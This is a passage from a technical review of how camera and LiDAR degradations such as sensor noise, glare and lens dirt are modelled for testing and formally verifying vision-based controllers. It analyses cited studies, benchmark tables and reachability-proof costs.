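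The bound on the average error over the whole ball has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the KL divergence and the radius, so it may be too loose to be useful in practice. There is also no bound on the error for the worst image in the set. Wong and Kolter give an example of a function whose average tends to zero while its peak grows without limit, and a search for failures would move toward such a peak.

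Both theorems also take the loss on the pair as given, so they do not show that the network generalises to new images. Wong and Kolter measured generalisation separately. For twelve corruptions of small test photographs, the closest match in the learned set had a mean squared error of about 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random draw.

A classifier trained against the worst images in the set reached 90.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary corrupted photographs, compared with 87.7 per cent for one trained directly on the corrupted photographs. On worst-case images at a medium radius, the figures were 66.1 and 37.2 per cent. The second comparison is biased towards the method because the same generator produced both the training and test images.

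### Certified classifiers

The classifier proofs by Wu and colleagues use generators of this kind and cover every latent value in such a ball. Proof tools of the time handled the generators' S-shaped output units poorly. Wu and colleagues enclosed each S-curve between straight lines, looked for a counterexample, and tightened the enclosure only where a counterexample was false. For one pair of networks, this slightly raised the average provable radius for fog, from 0.273 to 0.287.

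They then took 100 correctly classified images for each degradation and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of images with a proof at three radii, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Images and degradation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
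| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a proof is not necessarily one that fails, since the tool may have run out of time.

These radii, which Wu and colleagues call $\delta$, are measured in standard deviations in the latent space, not in amounts of fog. A radius of half a standard deviation covers at most 38 per cent of the prior's draws. Wong and Kolter used radii from 14 to 34 on the handwritten digits and the corrupted photographs. Their theorem requires a radius of at least $\sqrt K$, so at 0.5 it applies only if the KL divergence is below 0.125. In their experiments the divergence was 22 or more. The proofs are valid for the generated images, but the theorem gives little reason to think that these small balls contain the real foggy images.

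None of the degradations was random noise, and the proofs concern single images, not control.

### Generators of camera noise

Researchers who build denoising software have done much more work on random noise, because they need many matched pairs of clean and noisy pictures. In *Noise Synthesis for Low-Light Image Denoising with Diffusion Models*, Lu, Achddou and Süsstrunk (2025) trained a diffusion model, which starts from Gaussian noise and reshapes it in many small steps. They used pairs of raw photographs, one exposed for about 0.1 seconds and the other for about 10 seconds. One branch of the network processes each pixel separately, which suits photon noise, and the other also uses neighbouring pixels.

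The averaging problem came up here too. Each step trains with squared error, so its output is an average. If the noise to be generated has variance $s^2$ and the last step has to remove Gaussian noise of variance $q^2$, the output has variance

$$\frac{s^4}{s^2+q^2},$$

which is only half the correct value when $q=s$. Lu and colleagues reduced the loss by making the last steps very small.

To measure how realistic the noise was, they trained the same denoiser on noise from different sources and tested it on real photographs. Each column is labeled with the ratio between the long and short exposures. Scores are in dB, and higher is better. ELD is a detailed physical model that includes several kinds of electronic noise.

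| Noise used for training | ×100 | ×250 | ×300 | ×200, not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 42.40 | 39.68 | 36.95 | 41.04 |
| Photon and readout formula | 39.79 | 34.71 | 31.74 | 39.00 |
| ELD | 41.21 | 38.54 | 35.35 | **43.20** |
| Diffusion model | **42.55** | 39.67 | **37.24** | 41.36 |

The diffusion model matches real noise at the settings it trained on, while the simple formula does much worse in very low light. At the new ratio, which comes from a different dataset, ELD does better by 1.8 dB. Lu and colleagues attribute this to ELD sampling its parameters from a realistic range, which covers more noise levels. This matters for testing controllers because testers often want conditions more severe than any they have recorded.

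Bhatt and Kaiser applied a ready-made denoiser to real and synthetic noisy versions of the same scenes. For the iPhone's main camera, the denoiser scored 25.91 dB on real noise and 27.80 dB on their calibrated synthetic noise, a gap of 1.89 dB. When the synthetic noise was based on the noise values the phone stores in its files, the gap was 5.33 dB. For a professional Sony camera, calibration barely reduced the gap, from 1.36 to 1.31 dB. In all cases the synthetic noise was easier to remove than the real noise, so a controller test that uses it may be somewhat too lenient.

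Song and Rodríguez Muñoz's model generates realistic noise without a neural network. It generates a field of correlated Gaussian numbers, then uses a lookup table to convert each number into a pixel error that depends on the pixel's clean brightness. A denoiser trained on this noise scored 37.22 dB on real phone pictures, compared with 36.88 dB for one trained on noise from the best neural generator and 37.94 dB for one trained on real noise. The model takes 10 milliseconds per full HD frame, while the neural generators take 105 to 395. However, it needs matched clean and noisy pictures for every camera setting.

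A calibrated physical model is a better choice than a learned generator when matched images are scarce, when the test goes beyond recorded conditions, or when the noise severity must have a physical meaning. A learned generator is worth using mainly for very dark scenes that the training data cover well. The two can also be combined. *MERIT* (2026), which translates raw images from one camera to another, trains its generator to match the target sensor's measured relation between brightness and noise variance.

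### Noise from frame to frame

All these realism measures concern single images and denoisers. In a control loop, it also matters whether errors are correlated from one frame to the next.

Suppose an aircraft's controller corrects a tenth of the measured offset $p$ at every step, and the measurement has an error $e$:

$$p'=p-0.1\,(p+e).$$

If the error $e$ is drawn independently in every frame with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the aircraft wobbles around the centreline with a standard deviation of only 0.11 m, because most of the errors cancel. If $e$ is always 0.5 m, the aircraft settles 0.5 m off the centreline. If the errors still average zero but have a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, the wobble has a standard deviation of 0.35 m.

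Even redrawn noise cancels only partly when the system is nonlinear. For example, the braking car's command cannot exceed 1. If noise gives the command a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 before this limit applies, the limit reduces every value above 1 to 1 but doesn't raise the values below it, so the average command drops to 0.92. This adds about 0.8 m to the stopping distance from 15 m/s.

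In real sensors, photon and readout noise mostly change from frame to frame, but small manufacturing differences between pixels produce a fixed pattern. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, notes that this pattern stays the same in consecutive frames, so averaging over time cannot remove it, and finds that it is more pronounced in low light.

Bhatt and Kaiser, by contrast, consider fixed patterns irrelevant in modern sensors. Their method for measuring $a$ and $b$ could not detect one, because it subtracts two pictures, which cancels everything they have in common. Lu and colleagues found bands and an uneven offset at the bottom of very dark Sony frames, and their generator reproduced the offset only when it received each pixel's position. How much the pattern matters probably depends on the camera and the light, so it is worth measuring for the camera in use.

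Checks on single frames cannot distinguish a noise image drawn once and kept for the whole run from noise redrawn for every frame, because the distribution of any single frame is the same in both cases. The noise histogram, the structural similarity and the average estimator error on single images are therefore also the same, although the aircraft behaves quite differently.

The pattern can also be too weak to notice in one frame. If it has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the redrawn noise has 0.05, the pattern makes up only 4 per cent of the variance. In the average of 100 frames from a motionless camera, the redrawn noise falls to 0.005 while the pattern stays at 0.01 and dominates. A tester can measure the pattern this way, add it to every frame of a run, and redraw only the rest of the noise.

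With a learned generator, the tester must also decide whether to redraw $z$ in every frame or hold it fixed. Redrawing it would make fog flicker, while holding it fixed would freeze the sensor noise. A conditional variational autoencoder trained on single pairs cannot show which choice is right. If recordings of consecutive frames are not available, the tester should run the loop both ways. A large difference between the results suggests that such recordings are needed.

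## Glare, dirt and other abrupt or local faults

Low sun can emerge from behind a building and whiten part of an image from one frame to the next. Degradation models like those for contrast and blur handle such a fault badly. They are continuous functions of their inputs, so their output cannot jump when the state changes only slightly.

Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 0.4, and that glare turns it white (1.0) as soon as the car's heading passes 10°. A continuous network that gives 0.4 at 9° and 1.0 at 11° has to give every brightness in between at some heading between the two, although the real pixel never takes those values. If the network's output changes by at most $L$ per degree, this transition is at least $0.6/L$ degrees wide, so a width of 0.1° requires a slope of 6 per degree. At that slope, an error of 0.05° in the heading can change the pixel by 0.3.

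Random test runs would rarely land in a transition 0.1° wide, but a proof has to cover it, and a search for failures may end up there.

Training can make the transition much wider. If the sun's height varies between recordings, half of the images taken at headings between 8° and 12° might contain glare. The lowest-loss output is then 0.7 across that range, for the same reason that training averages out sensor noise.

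Latent variables do not remove the problem. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that if the real data fall into separate groups, such as images with and without glare, a continuous generator with the usual latent variables has a positive probability of producing images that belong to neither group. In the experiments of *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022), trained generators produced as few in-between samples as their steepness allowed.

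### Defining smooth and abrupt

Waite and colleagues therefore treat two kinds of degradation separately. They call them "benign" and "adversarial" noise, but smooth and abrupt are better names because no attacker is involved. Let $\Delta_x$ be the degraded image minus the clean one in state $x$, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ be the largest difference in any component. Their definition calls a degradation smooth if

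$$\forall \varepsilon_x>0\;\;\exists\,\varepsilon_\Delta>0:\quad \lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_x\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert\Delta_x-\Delta_{x'}\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_\Delta$$

for all states $x$ and $x'$. In words, for any distance between two states there is some limit on how much the degradation can differ. But such a limit always exists for images. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so two values of $\Delta$ can differ by at most 2, and $\varepsilon_\Delta=2$ works for every degradation, including glare that flickers on and off. Read literally, the definition makes every bounded degradation smooth.

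The accompanying text describes noise that "changes slowly across the state space", so the intention is clear. Swapping the two quantifiers would give ordinary uniform continuity, which rules out jumps but still allows very steep changes. Fixing both numbers in advance would be better, for example by allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.1 when the state changes by at most 0.01.

The mountain car's contrast rule barely passes this test. At a contrast of 0.3, $\Delta$ is $0.7\,(m-y)$ for a pixel $y$ and mean grey $m$. When the car (0.2) moves onto a white pixel (1.0), $\Delta$ changes by 0.56 over about one image column, or 0.06 units of track, which is a rate of 0.09 per 0.01 units. The effect of even a plain loss of contrast changes noticeably between nearby states because the difference image moves with the car.

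The second definition calls a degradation abrupt if there is a set of states $X_a$ and a number $\varepsilon_a>0$ such that

$$\lVert\Delta_x-\Delta_{x_a}\rVert_\infty>\varepsilon_a\quad\text{for all }x\in X\text{ and all }x_a\in X_a .$$

$X_a$ is supposed to contain the states with the fault. But $x$ ranges over all states, including those in $X_a$, so $x$ and $x_a$ can be the same state, and then the difference is zero. Only the empty set meets the condition, and it does so trivially, so every degradation would count as abrupt.

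Waite and colleagues evidently meant $x$ to lie outside $X_a$. Even with that correction, the definition requires a jump along the whole border of the faulty region. Glare that appears suddenly at 10° and fades out gradually by 40° would not count as abrupt, because the degradation is almost the same on either side of 40°. It would be simpler to call a degradation abrupt whenever it fails the corrected test for smoothness, so that one pair of nearby states with very different degradation is enough.

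Some abrupt faults affect the whole image, such as the overexposure that can occur when a car leaves a tunnel. Dirt is local, but it stays in the same place on the lens whatever the car does, so a continuous network could learn a fixed patch of it quite easily. The splash that puts the dirt there is sudden, but the car's state does not determine when it happens.

### Flagging and replacing values

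For abrupt faults, Waite and colleagues replace the image generator with a classifier. Building and using it takes four steps:

1. For each recorded measurement, compute the clean measurement $g_c(x)$ for the same state.
2. Compare the two at every pixel or laser ray $d$. The label is 1 (faulty) if they differ by more than a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a network $c_n$ to predict these labels from the state and the clean measurement.
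4. In the control loop, round each prediction to 0 or 1 and replace the flagged values with a default $y_a$.

If $q_d$ is the rounded flag for pixel or ray $d$, and $v_d$ is its clean value, the model's output there is

$$(1-q_d)\,v_d+q_d\,y_a .$$

The default is white for glare and the maximum range for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The network is still continuous, but the rounding allows the output to jump. The rounding also means that a proof has to follow both of the classifier's answers whenever it flags some states in a set but not others.

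The threshold also picks up errors unrelated to faults, such as a wrong estimate of the car's heading. In the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide, the car is 0.75 m from the wall, and a ray at 11.5° to the wall travels 3.76 m. If the heading estimate is off by 1°, the computed distance can be 4.12 m, and a threshold of 0.3 m would label a healthy ray as faulty. The same heading error changes the distance straight to the side by about 0.1 mm. Waite and colleagues chose the threshold that brought the modelled scans closest to the real ones, which reduces such mislabelling only on average.

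Most rays are healthy, so a network could score well by never flagging anything. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) avoids plain accuracy as a measure for this reason. Waite and colleagues gave faulty rays four times the weight of healthy ones in the training loss. If a ray fails with probability $p$ in some state, the best output under this weighting is

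$$\frac{4p}{4p+(1-p)},$$

which exceeds one half as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.2. With the usual cut-off at one half, a ray that really fails 30 per cent of the time would fail on every visit to that state, and one that fails 10 per cent of the time would never fail. A tester who wants realistic failure rates should correct for the weighting and draw the flags at random.

Researchers who simulate LiDAR use similar flags. *A Probabilistic Formulation of LiDAR Mapping with Neural Radiance Fields* (2024) also trains a yes-or-no estimate for each ray with cross-entropy. In *DRUM*, Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate scans with missing rays, turned the gaps into a yes-or-no mask and applied it to simulated distances. They trained a network on the simulated scans to mark cars and pedestrians, and tested it on real scans. The average overlap with the correct regions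 was 1.7 per cent without missing rays in training, 40.2 per cent when every ray was equally likely to be missing, and 46.7 per cent with the diffusion model's pattern. Most of the improvement came from including missing rays at all, but their placement also helped.

### The racing car

Waite and colleagues tested their classifier on real data from a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR rather than a camera. They did not test the suggestion of turning glare pixels white.

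The recordings come from *Case Study* (2019), an earlier paper by Ivanov and others. They trained twelve controllers in simulation and let each drive a real car around a hallway corner ten times, for seven seconds per run. The controllers received 21 of the sensor's 1,081 rays and returned a steering angle of up to 15° in either direction. When a shiny surface deflected a ray, the scan showed open space where there was a wall.

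With most of the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, the number fell to 76. Two of the controllers had passed a safety proof based on clean scans. Each completed nine runs in the covered hallway, but in the uncovered one, one controller completed two of its ten runs and the other completed none. This is strong evidence that a proof with a clean sensor model can miss important faults.

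Waite and colleagues trained on 115 of these runs. The recordings didn't include the car's positions, so the researchers estimated them from the scans with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses and keeps those that fit the scans. The faulty rays may therefore have distorted the positions used to label the scans.

They trained classifiers of five sizes, measured the whole-scan accuracy of each (the share of scans in which all 21 flags are right), and then simulated the car with each one. The last row of the table, calculated for this report, gives the average difference between the real and simulated percentages of safe runs over the twelve controllers.

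| Hidden layers × units per layer | 3 × 100 | 4 × 100 | 5 × 100 | 6 × 100 | 6 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scan accuracy (%) | 61 | 77 | 87 | 98 | 100 |
| Average difference in safe runs (points) | 14.2 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 |

Whole-scan accuracy is a strict measure, since 61 per cent would correspond to 97.7 per cent accuracy per ray if errors on different rays were independent. The rise in whole-scan accuracy from 61 to 100 per cent did not bring the simulated crash rates any closer to the real ones.

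The results for individual controllers show where the match is poor. Each controller was trained with one of two learning algorithms, DDPG or TD3, and has 64 or 128 units per layer.

| Controller | Real runs, surfaces covered (% safe) | Real runs, surfaces uncovered (% safe) | Simulated runs, five classifiers (% safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 90 | 0 | 8 to 25 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 90 | 20 | 20 to 43 |
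| DDPG 64, no. 3 | 100 | 80 | 82 to 97 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 100 | 80 | 62 to 75 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 70 | 40 | 84 to 89 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | 90 | 0 | 27 to 32 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 80 | 90 | 64 to 100 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 100 | 90 | 74 to 92 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 100 | 90 | 72 to 100 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 90 | 90 | 95 to 100 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 90 | 90 | 78 to 98 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | 90 | 90 | 86 to 100 |

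The simulation separates the fragile controllers from the robust ones fairly well, with one clear exception. DDPG 128, no. 2 was safe in 40 per cent of real runs and in 84 to 89 per cent of simulated ones. With about ten real runs per controller, chance could explain many of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain this one. If the true rate were 84 per cent, four or fewer safe runs out of ten would occur about once in 500 times. The other poor match, 0 per cent in real runs and 27 to 32 per cent in simulation, is less certain, because a controller with a true rate of 29 per cent would fail all ten runs about 3 per cent of the time.

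Waite and colleagues describe the real and simulated crash counts as "very close". Their main text lists four controllers, and the worst match between the counts appears only in the appendix. They report that the steering commands for real and modelled scans were close on average but sometimes differed by the full 30°.

A much simpler fault model did about as well. *Case Study* removed five rays at random near the corner and simulated four of the controllers. The simulated safe rates were 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent, compared with real rates of 0, 40, 90 and 90 per cent. The average difference is 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the 5 × 100 classifier on the same four controllers and 19 for the largest classifier. The comparison is small, and Ivanov and his co-authors designed these faults after looking at a scan that had led to a crash. Still, there is no evidence here that the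 learned model was worth the extra effort for predicting crashes. In later simulated runs by Geng and colleagues, most of the perception error also occurred at the corner.

Waite and colleagues used all 115 runs for training and held none out for testing. They argue that the simulated runs partly serve as a test because they deviate somewhat from the recorded ones, but the simulated runs pass the same reflective surfaces in the same hallway. The largest classifier has about 210,000 weights and biases and receives the car's position, so it could memorise where rays fail. Unlike *LiDAR-RT* (2024), the racing car's classifier does not distinguish missing rays caused by the scene, for example by reflective materials, from those caused by the sensor, so a new hallway would probably require new recordings.

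### Why a camera is harder

A camera has far more values to flag. Even the small mountain car image has 600 pixels. If each flag were right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 55 per cent of images would have every pixel flagged correctly.

Glare also brightens pixels without turning them white. The glare formula for driving images in *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) has a bright core, a wide halo and a veil over the whole frame. At full severity, the veil alone raises a pixel value of 0.40 to 0.61, but raises a value of 0.80 only to 0.87. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier's labels would mark the darker pixel as faulty, and the model would turn it white. Much of the dark part of the image could disappear, although a real camera would still show it with reduced contrast. A better design would use a smooth model for the veil and halo and flag only the pixels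 that the glare saturates.

### Placing the fault over the hazard

Guo and Song mainly study whether it matters which part of the image a fault covers. Benchmarks that degrade the whole frame cannot isolate this effect, because they reduce image quality and hide other road users at the same time. Guo and Song's benchmark, HIDE, uses 691 moments from real drives in Singapore and Boston, each with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. It places artificial glare or lens dirt either over that hazard or, with the same severity, at the same height near the side of the frame.

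They tested three driving models that turn camera images and text input into a planned path. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive plan five seconds ahead, and Impromptu-VLA plans three. A plan counts as a collision if it overlaps with the recorded position of a hazard at the same moment. On undegraded images the collision rate was 16.1 per cent for AutoVLA and 2.4 per cent for Qwen-Drive. The table gives the change in percentage points:

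| Degradation | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt over the hazard | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| Dirt elsewhere | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | +3.8 | not given |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | −0.4 | +2.8 |
| Severe glare over the hazard | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| Fog over the whole frame | +4.1 | +8.7 |

Both faults raised AutoVLA's collision rate when they covered the hazard but had no clear effect elsewhere in the frame. With dirt over the hazard, its plans were on average 0.64 m longer than on clean images, so it did not slow down. Impromptu-VLA's plans were also slightly longer (by 0.17 m) when dirt covered the hazard than when it covered the side of the frame, but none of them collided in its 134 scenes.

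Qwen-Drive fits the pattern less well. It shortened its plans by 1.10 m when dirt covered the hazard, a sensible reaction, and its collision rate hardly changed. But moderate glare away from the hazard raised the collision rate by 2.8 points, more than severe glare over the hazard did, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The result contradicts the paper's general statement that a fault away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged. Fog, which has no specific location in the image, did the most damage.

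Guo and Song also added the artificial dirt to real night recordings. Moving it from the side of the frame onto the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.4 points for AutoVLA and 9.0 for Qwen-Drive, so the caution Qwen-Drive showed in daylight did not prevent more collisions at night.

The two positions are not perfectly matched. By the published formula, the dirt is a disc with an area equal to 34 per cent of the image. When the disc is near the side of the image, about 14 per cent of it falls outside. When it is over the hazard, it also hides much of the surrounding road. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing the hazard and its surroundings, with slightly more of the image covered than when the dirt is at the side.

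A more serious limitation is that the test did not execute the plans, so they could not affect the next image. AutoVLA's collisions on clean images mostly involve stationary cars that it reaches after about 4.5 seconds, and in closed loop it would plan again long before then. Within the first three seconds, only 0.6 per cent of its clean plans collided. Dirt over the hazard raised this by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. In closed loop, the effect of dirt could be much smaller than in this test, or larger if the dirt stayed on the lens and the car kept going.

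### Repair from earlier frames

Brief faults did little harm to AutoVLA, which receives four frames covering the last 1.5 seconds. Severe glare over the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.8 points when it affected all four frames, but by only 0.4 points when it affected just the newest. Guo and Song used this finding to build a repair method that needs no training. It keeps the last clean frame and looks for regions that have since become saturated or lost their texture. If these make up at most a quarter of the image, it fills them in from the old frame. Otherwise it replaces the whole image with the old frame.

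On 600 of the original scenes, this lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent with dirt over the hazard and from 20.8 to 16.0 per cent with severe glare. It lowered Qwen-Drive's rate in fog from 11.7 to 4.0 per cent. Guo and Song then finalised a revised version, which also removes haze, and tested it on 599 new scenes. With dirt over the hazard, the collision rate fell from 25.6 to 21.5 per cent for AutoVLA and from 13.4 to 7.3 per cent for Qwen-Drive. AutoVLA's improvement under glare, from 25.3 to 23.4 per cent, was too small to rule out chance.

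In these tests, the old frame came from two seconds earlier. The cars in the original scenes had a median speed of 1.9 m/s, so they had typically moved about 4 m in that time. At 15 m/s a car would move 30 m, and a pedestrian who stepped into the road during those two seconds would be missing from the old frame. Dirt can also stay on a lens for hours, which would leave no recent clean frame to use. The repair seems reasonable for a short burst of glare at low speed, but its results do not justify relying on it for longer or at higher speeds.

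### Position as a test input

Average severity can be a poor guide to the danger of a local fault. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate a camera's health from a single image and compared its score with an object detector's accuracy as severity increased. The correlation was 0.95 for fog and 0.99 for rain, but only 0.25 for an obstructed lens. Aher explains that an obstruction lowers the detector's accuracy much less when it doesn't overlap with an object.

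Placing dirt at random dilutes its measured effect on collisions. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset for testing perception, adds artificial dirt at three severities and scatters the patches at random. If dirt covers a tenth of the image, it hides a given small hazard in roughly one image out of ten. If hiding the hazard raised the collision rate by 5 percentage points, the average rise would then be only 0.5 points, which a tester could easily dismiss as chance.

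A degradation model for glare or dirt should therefore take the fault's row, column and severity as inputs. The image changes continuously as a soft-edged patch moves across it, so a small network could in principle learn the effect without the smearing that a sudden onset causes. The tester can then run the control loop with the patch over the hazard, compare the result with that for the same patch elsewhere, and search the remaining positions for failures.

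## Formal verification with a generator in the loop

A proof about a vision-based controller has to cover a set of images, and ranges of pixel values describe such a set badly. If the mountain car is between −0.5 and −0.3, each pixel along that stretch of track is dark for some positions and light for others. A tool that lets every pixel vary separately must also cover images with two cars, half a car or no car, and no controller can act sensibly on all of them.

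Joining the generator to the controller, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, removes most of these impossible images. For the mountain car, the combined network computes

$$u=h\big(g_n(g_c(p),\delta),\,v\big)$$

from only three inputs: the position $p$, the velocity $v$ and the severity $\delta$. The 600 pixels become intermediate values inside the network. An image without a car can now enter the set only if the generator itself draws one. Each latent variable would add one more input.

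The proof tool then computes the reachable set, beginning with the set of starting states. At each step, it bounds the actions that can follow from the current set and applies the law of motion to get the set of next states. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the tool encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states that no run can reach.

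### How the enclosure grows

An enclosure can keep growing even when the controller works, as happens with the aircraft controller that corrects a tenth of the measured offset at every step. Its law is $p'=p-0.1\,(p+e)$, which simplifies to $p'=0.9p-0.1e$. If the offset $p$ starts within 1 m of the centreline and the measurement error $e$ stays within 0.5 m, the next offset is at most 0.95 m. A tool that first bounds the correction (at most 0.15 m) and then subtracts it from $p$ as if the two were unrelated gets 1.15 m. After ten steps the true limit is 0.67 m and the tool's is 3.4 m. The tool's limit grows because the calculation leaves out the fact that the controller steers left when the aircraft is on the right.

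Verisig, the tool Waite and colleagues used, keeps track of such dependencies with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function $f$ over a range $D$ is a polynomial $q$ with an error interval $I$, such that $f(x)$ lies in $q(x)+I$ for every $x$ in $D$. For example, when $z$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, $\tanh z$ is within 0.004 of $z-z^3/3$. The difference $z-\tanh z$ is therefore within 0.004 of $z^3/3$, so it is at most 0.046 in size. Subtracting the two ranges as if they were unrelated would give a bound of 0.96.

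Halving the range of $z$ makes the error interval about thirty times smaller. Proof tools therefore cut the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately, which improves accuracy but multiplies the number of proofs.

### The mountain car proofs

Waite and colleagues wanted to prove that the car reaches the goal with a reward of at least 90. Whether a system eventually reaches a goal is undecidable in general, so they set a deadline of 200 steps:

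$$p_0\in[-0.59,-0.4]\;\Longrightarrow\;p_{200}\ge 0.45\ \text{ and the reward is at least } 90 .$$

They cut the range of starting positions into pieces 0.00025 wide. If the proof for a piece took longer than 24 hours, they cut it into five and tried again. The tool eventually proved every piece safe. The last column of the table is the number of pieces multiplied by the average time.

| Degradation | Starting positions | Severity | Pieces | Average time per piece | Total |
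|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | −0.59 to −0.4 | 0.3 to 2 | 816 | 48,396 s (13.4 h) | 11,000 h |
| Blur | −0.59 to −0.4 | 0 to 0.3 | 2,057 | 62,476 s (17.4 h) | 35,700 h |
| Contrast and blur | −0.55 to −0.4 | 0.5 to 2 and 0 to 0.15 | 1,272 | 61,395 s (17.1 h) | 21,700 h |

The three totals add up to about 68,000 hours, or 7.8 years. Waite and colleagues ran the proofs in parallel. If each proof occupied one core, their server with 95 cores would need about a month for all of them. (They ran the blur proofs on a computing cluster instead, which they give as the reason for the longer times.)

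The number of pieces roughly indicates how hard the proofs were. A range of 0.19 contains 760 pieces of the original width, and cutting a piece into five adds four more. The 816 pieces for contrast therefore imply 14 cuts. The same arithmetic gives 168 cuts for the combined degradations and about 324 for blur. If the average times exclude the abandoned attempts, those attempts add about 12,000 hours.

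The piece counts also suggest that only the starting position was divided, and that each proof covered the whole severity range. This is probably feasible because the severity stays fixed during a run, so the polynomials can carry it as a single variable from the first step to the last. One column of the small image spans about 240 pieces, so each proof covers a range of starting positions only about 1/240 of a pixel wide. The car also always starts at rest. If the starting velocity varied and needed 100 pieces, the work would grow a hundredfold.

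For the combined degradations, Waite and colleagues left out the starts between −0.59 and −0.55, a fifth of the range. They say that having both networks in the loop takes more time and that the controller is less robust near −0.59. The second reason is more worrying, because the combined proof does not cover the starts where degraded images seem most likely to make the car fail. The proof also uses the narrower severity ranges in which the chained models had performed acceptably.

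Waite and colleagues also proved that their LiDAR racing car gets round the corner, after adding a small network that reconstructs clean scans from faulty ones. The starting positions lay on a line only 20 cm wide, with a fixed heading, but the proof still took 8,236 pieces and about 25,000 hours in total. Whenever the tool could not determine whether a ray was faulty or which wall it would hit, it had to follow each possibility. This produced an average of 6.9 branches per piece, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the mountain car. They did not drive the real car with the added network, so the proof cannot be compared with real runs.

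### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues use a grid instead of Taylor models. They divide the state space into cells, compute which cells the system can enter from each cell, and follow these transitions through time. In the older version of this method, which Katz and colleagues used, the enclosure grows for two reasons. Within a step, the tool bounds the action separately from the state and loses the connection between them, as in the aircraft example. Between steps, it rounds the result outward to whole cells.

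Composition reduces the error within a step by attaching the law of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the tool bounds the next state directly. This worked for the braking car but failed for the aircraft, whose law of motion contains the tangent of the steering angle. The tool's first rough bound on the angle was so wide that the tangent became infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to a slower method that tracks exactly how the network's output depends on its input, but it can handle only moderately sized networks with piecewise linear units.

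Unrolling reduces the rounding error by joining two or three passes through the loop into one network, with a copy of the generator and the controller for each pass, and rounding only at the end. Each pass makes the network longer and adds its own latent variables.

For an aircraft starting in a single cell, the older method finds 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition reduces this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 25. From the full range of starting states, the reachable set settles at 661 cells with the older method, 383 with composition and 240 with both.

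The braking car is harder to verify because its state changes so little in one step of a twentieth of a second. Each cell is 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s high. A car moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 cm in one step and slows by at least 0.13 m/s. The analysis rounds this result to whole cells, which puts the car's possible speed back up to 0.3 m/s and its possible position up to 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. In the analysis, the car therefore never slows down and eventually hits the obstacle. With single steps, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even one with a nearly stationary car 60 m away. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe and three steps proved 2,669, which left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells open.

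Slowing the controller down made the proof easier. At ten images a second instead of twenty, only 7.4 per cent of the cells remained open, and at five, 3.5 per cent. But the slower controllers were slightly worse in simulation, with 1.7 and 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells. The share of proved cells is therefore a poor basis for choosing between controllers.

Safety can depend on the camera images in only about 2,900 cells. About 3,770 others are safe whatever the images show, because the car slows down even without a braking command, and another 3,310 or so contain a state from which even full braking comes too late. The three-step method proved fewer cells safe than a calculation that uses only the equations of motion.

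### The sun's height as an input

Akinwande and colleagues improved both the generator and the proof method. Their colour generator takes the car's state and the sun's altitude. A first layer turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 pattern, and three further stages double its resolution to 32 by 32. The sun's altitude $z$ enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel $H$ of the picture:

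$$H\;\to\;\gamma(z)\,H+\beta(z).$$

The state therefore mainly controls where things are, and the sun controls how bright they look. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives, each with a sun altitude between 0° and 90°. They trained the model on 150 of the drives and tested it on frames from 50 other drives. The model has 28,591 parameters, and training took about half a minute. Its loss compares only images, so the model is not fitted to a particular controller.

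They then compared their models with the older adversarial generators on test frames. A good generator has a low root mean square error (RMSE) and a high structural similarity (SSIM).

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Adversarial | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Runway | New, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Runway | New, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
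| Road, grey | Adversarial | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Road, grey | New | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
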